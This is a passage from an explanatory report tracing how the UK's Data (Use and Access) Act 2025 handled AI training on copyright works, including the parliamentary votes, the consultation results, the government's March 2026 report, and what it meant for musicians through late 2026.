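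Brennan's speech came closest to the union's own worry. News had just emerged that the major labels were negotiating with Suno, a company whose app generates songs on request. He expected them to agree a cheap licence, take shares in the AI companies and leave creators out. "The Musicians' Union will not be represented in there," he said. He thought that Kidron's amendments would have strengthened the labels' bargaining position, but the labels would still not have had to share their gains with creators. He therefore asked ministers to use an existing forum on musicians' pay, run through the Intellectual Property Office, to insist that creators take part. He also called for rights over a person's voice, image, name and likeness, much as Pohl had in 2024. Jones replied that creators must have a voice in the government's working groups, but that would not give them a place in private negotiations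 between Suno and a label.

Lord Pannick, a barrister and peer with no party affiliation, asked how much weight the government had given to the American administration's wishes. Jones said there were "no side deals" in the trade agreement with the United States, which did not directly answer his question.

The Lords voted to insist by 221 to 116. Kidron was right that this could not kill the bill, though it did, as Knight said, leave the bill one Commons vote from falling. By promising to stop, Kidron made that outcome less likely, but she also showed ministers that they could refuse without facing her again.

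### 10 and 11 June: how it ended

When the bill returned to the Commons on 10 June, Bryant thanked Kidron for her promise and quoted it to MPs, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). MPs then rejected the transparency provisions by 304 votes to 189 (MPA, *Policy Download*, 2025). They avoided double insistence by sending amendments to the Lords in place of 49F. The government had offered the same amendments on 4 June, when peers chose to insist instead. Under the rules they counted as an alternative, so the bill survived, although ministers had conceded nothing new. Kiehl wrote in *Government Has Avoided a Parliamentary Nightmare Coming True* (2025) that the phrase "double insistence" had been giving the government sleepless nights.

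On 11 June, Jones asked the Lords to drop 49F and accept the Commons amendments. Kidron called it a "pretence" that these amendments were a real alternative, but she kept her word and did not lead another challenge. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer who sits without a party, proposed a new amendment, 49U, instead.

Berkeley proposed to change the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act itself. AI firms would have had to state publicly which copyright works they had used without a licence from the rights holder, and how they had obtained them. Rights holders would have enforced the rule through the courts, so it needed no regulator and, he argued, did not engage financial privilege. Developers worried about their trade secrets could have kept their training data private by buying licences, which would have benefited creators. Lord Freyberg added that businesses already have to tell collecting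 societies, which gather royalties for creators, which works they use.

The exemption for licensed works would have suited labels better than session players. Once a label had licensed its catalogue, the developer would not have had to disclose those recordings, so the session players on them would have learned nothing from the new rule.

A peer asked Jones why the government would not at least take a power it could use later. According to Westminster Brief, she said the government's existing powers were "sufficient" to make regulations once it had finished its work. That is hard to reconcile with Kyle and Bryant's earlier statements to MPs that the subject needed comprehensive legislation that Parliament could debate in full.

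Berkeley had said he would force a vote if he got no meaningful response. The Liberal Democrats and the senior Conservative Lord Forsyth offered their support, but the Conservative front bench did not want another round. Berkeley said many Labour peers felt torn and he did not want to put them through it again. "Enough probably is enough," he told the House. He withdrew his amendment without a vote, the Lords accepted the government's version, and the bill received Royal Assent on 19 June.

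## What the Act required and what followed, June 2025 to December 2026

The text the Lords accepted on 11 June put duties on ministers instead of developers. Sections 135 to 137 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to publish an economic impact assessment, a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, and a statement of progress towards both. The assessment and the report were due within nine months, by 18 March 2026. The progress statement was due within six months, unless ministers had already published the other two documents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Bill requiring inquiry into use of copyright works*.

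Section 136 of the Act required ministers to consider the four options in the consultation paper in their report, and to "make proposals" on technical controls, developers' access to data, disclosure of the works they use, licensing, and enforcement, including enforcement by a regulator. The proposals also had to cover AI systems developed outside the UK. The Act therefore included most of the subjects in Kidron's January package, but only as topics for a report.

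Section 136 does not require the "proposals" to be changes in the law or to include a draft bill, so a plan for further talks would satisfy it. Kidron's amendment 49F would have required draft legislation on transparency, but the Commons rejected it. Some law firms' notes on the Act wrongly say that ministers promised such legislation.

The section also left out many of the union's members. It required ministers to consider the effect of their proposals on copyright owners and on people who develop or use AI. The Act defines copyright by reference to Part 1 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, but performers' rights are in Part 2. Ministers were therefore allowed, but not required, to consider how their proposals would affect a session player who owns no copyright.

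### Who answered the consultation, and what they wanted

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) on 15 December, three days before the first deadline. The statement mostly describes meetings. Ministers had held three roundtables by September. The expert working groups that Kyle had promised MPs in May did not start until late November, and the one on transparency met on 2 December, more than five months after the Act passed. The groups had over 50 members in total. DSIT listed the members' sectors, which included music, but not their organisations.

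The statement also gave the first results of the consultation. A little over 11,500 people and organisations had replied, about 10,100 of them through an online survey and the rest by email. About 80 officials at the Intellectual Property Office read the replies, because the government had promised to do the analysis without AI. Of the survey respondents, 88 per cent preferred option 1, which would require a licence in all cases. 7 per cent wanted no change to the law, 3 per cent chose the government's plan for an exception with an opt-out, and 0.5 per cent chose a broad exception with no opt-out.

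In its March 2026 report, the UK government also counted the preferences in the emails. That cut support for option 1 to 81 per cent and raised support for no change to 10 per cent, while support for the opt-out stayed at 3 per cent.

These figures do not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to reply, many of them were creators, and just under a third of the replies followed templates that campaigners had circulated. But even if every template reply backed option 1, excluding them all would still leave its support above 70 per cent. The mix of respondents is a more serious limit, because most technology companies that replied favoured one of the two exceptions, but there were far fewer of them.

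A large majority chose option 1, but the government found that many of them were content with copyright law as it stood and preferred option 1 to option 0 because they wanted transparency measures to help them enforce it. Kidron had made the same argument in the Lords. More than 90 per cent of those who answered a separate question agreed that AI developers should disclose the sources of their training material.

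Although the two sides agreed on the principle, many creative businesses wanted developers to identify individual works, while technology companies preferred general, voluntary disclosure. techUK said models vary so much that any rules must be "proportionate and appropriately scoped". Some of its members saw the opt-out as the minimum Britain needed to stay competitive.

Developers gave the government practical reasons against requiring lists of individual works. One item can contain several works with different owners, reliable metadata is often missing, and developers do not use everything they collect. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said that software could not identify works accurately enough, so staff would have to check by hand, which small firms could not afford. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, replied that, in its experience,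 good documentation is not a great burden with the right tools. That supports a duty to describe datasets, but it is weaker evidence for requiring the much finer detail in Kidron's amendment 63.

### The report of March 2026

The government published its report on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. It dropped the opt-out, saying that a broad exception of this kind "is no longer the government's preferred way forward".

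Opposition from musicians and other creators was only part of the reason. Several AI companies also disliked the plan, because they expected so many owners to opt out that too little training material would remain. Creators feared that opting out would be so difficult that most works would stay available and developers would have no reason to buy licences. The government said it could not tell which would happen. It also doubted that an exception would bring much training to Britain, since developers could still choose countries with looser rules.

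The UK government described the economic impact assessment as an illustration of the likely costs and benefits, and used it to identify where more evidence was needed. Ministers then gave the lack of evidence as a reason to put off reform. In *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons points out that ministers had declined to back any of the four main options after five years of consultation. The delay had one advantage for musicians, because commercial AI training in the UK still required a licence.

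The government agreed with much of the campaigners' reasoning on transparency. It accepted that creators often do not know whether a developer has used their work, and that more openness "can help right holders assert their rights". But it did not propose a legal duty of transparency. It planned to work with industry and experts on "best practice on input transparency", which would inform "any future potential legislation", and to monitor how disclosure rules worked in other countries.

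Voluntary best practice suits companies that already want to be open. Most major AI companies, for example, publish details of their web crawlers, which is part of what amendment 62 would have required. Some respondents complained of "stealth crawling", in which unlabelled crawlers get round a website's instructions. Voluntary guidance is unlikely to stop a company that does this deliberately, and Kidron had designed her package to deal with such companies.

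Some respondents had suggested a compromise in which developers would publish a general account of their sources, and copyright owners who suspected a breach could ask for details about particular works, much as people can ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. This would have met Bryant's objection to publishing millions of web addresses and most of the worry about trade secrets, but developers would still have had to find out what they had used. The government recorded the idea but did not adopt it.

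British musicians could get some information through foreign laws. Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material, including the main public datasets and the crawlers they used. California has required a "high-level summary of datasets" since January 2026. Neither law requires a list of individual works, and the EU also protects trade secrets. A songwriter might therefore learn that a developer had used a large collection of web pages without learning whether it included her song.

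The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which Stowell had chaired until early 2025, ran its own inquiry into AI and copyright. It reported shortly before the government did, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). Ministers promised to consider its findings carefully as they continued their work.

### Models trained abroad

In 2025 the High Court had already ruled, in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, that a model trained abroad could in principle be an "infringing copy" when brought into the UK, but only if the model itself contains a copy of a protected work. The judge found no evidence that Stability's image generator did, so Getty lost on this point. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

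If the ruling stands, disclosure alone would not be enough for many musicians. A list of training data could prove that a Californian company had copied a song, but not that its model still contained the song. Kidron's amendment 61 would have avoided this problem by applying UK law to the copying itself.

The government decided not to fill the gap, at least until the courts had finished. It feared that some companies would withdraw their models from Britain, and that small British firms building products on them would suffer. The present law is already harder on small firms. The government noted that large developers can move their training abroad, while a British company that adapts a finished model with specialist data is more likely to do the copying in the UK, where it needs a licence.

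### Consent and the labels' own deals

After the Act passed, the Musicians' Union continued to press for a transparency duty, including in its 2025 motion to the TUC. Its older demand for creator consent depended on a different part of the government's report.

The part on licensing offered the union little. The government said, "We propose not to intervene in the licensing market at this stage". Many rights holders had wanted ministers to make developers disclose what they used, and then leave owners to negotiate. Ministers left owners to negotiate but did not act on disclosure. Even the full request would have fallen short for the union, because it left out creator consent.

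Some evidence in the report supported the union's fears about money. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents creators in several fields, said that few licensing deals had benefited individuals and that any payments would be very small. The government said it was unclear how much of the income would reach individuals and small businesses rather than larger rights holders. It promised to monitor the market, but this would not give session players a right to payment from their labels.

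The Act gave creators nothing to enforce, so the dispute with the labels continued within the industry. The coalition of music makers' groups that warned labels and publishers in June 2026 was asking them to change their conduct voluntarily.

Pohl had asked in 2024 for a right over voice and image, and ministers were more receptive to this. The March report proposed to explore protection against "digital replicas", meaning realistic AI imitations of a person's voice or face, and to consider whether a new right would help. Such a right could protect a singer whose voice an AI system imitates, but it would do less for a violinist, because a model can learn from her playing without producing anything listeners would recognise as hers.

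### The transparency duty in late 2026

In March the government had also announced a review of how creators can control the use of their work online, and the best practice on transparency became part of that review. In April Edward Phelan's petition on Parliament's website, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose the works used to train AI in enough detail for creators to recognise their own. It passed 10,000 signatures in August, so the government had to reply.

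The government answered on 27 August that ministers were considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. The working group had discussed much the same questions the previous December. The government would also examine proposals "such as the statutory transparency duty proposed by the petition". It had therefore neither accepted nor ruled out a duty, and it gave no date for a decision.

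By October, after the government had reorganised its departments, it was unclear who would make the decision. Caroline Dinenage, still chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries. In her letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, when the government would publish its review of creator control, and when it would start the consultation on digital replicas that it had planned for the summer.

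General AI legislation offered no quick alternative. On 30 November Andy Burnham, by then Prime Minister, told a committee of MPs that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. The government had set no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham wanted AI developers to be more transparent, but his proposals concerned the safety of advanced systems and incident reporting, and would not require companies to tell musicians which songs they had copied.

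Lord Berkeley's last amendment in June 2025 would have changed the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act to require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they had trained on. Ministers could use the same route at any time, without waiting for an AI bill. At the start of December 2026 they had not done so, and UK law still did not require this disclosure.
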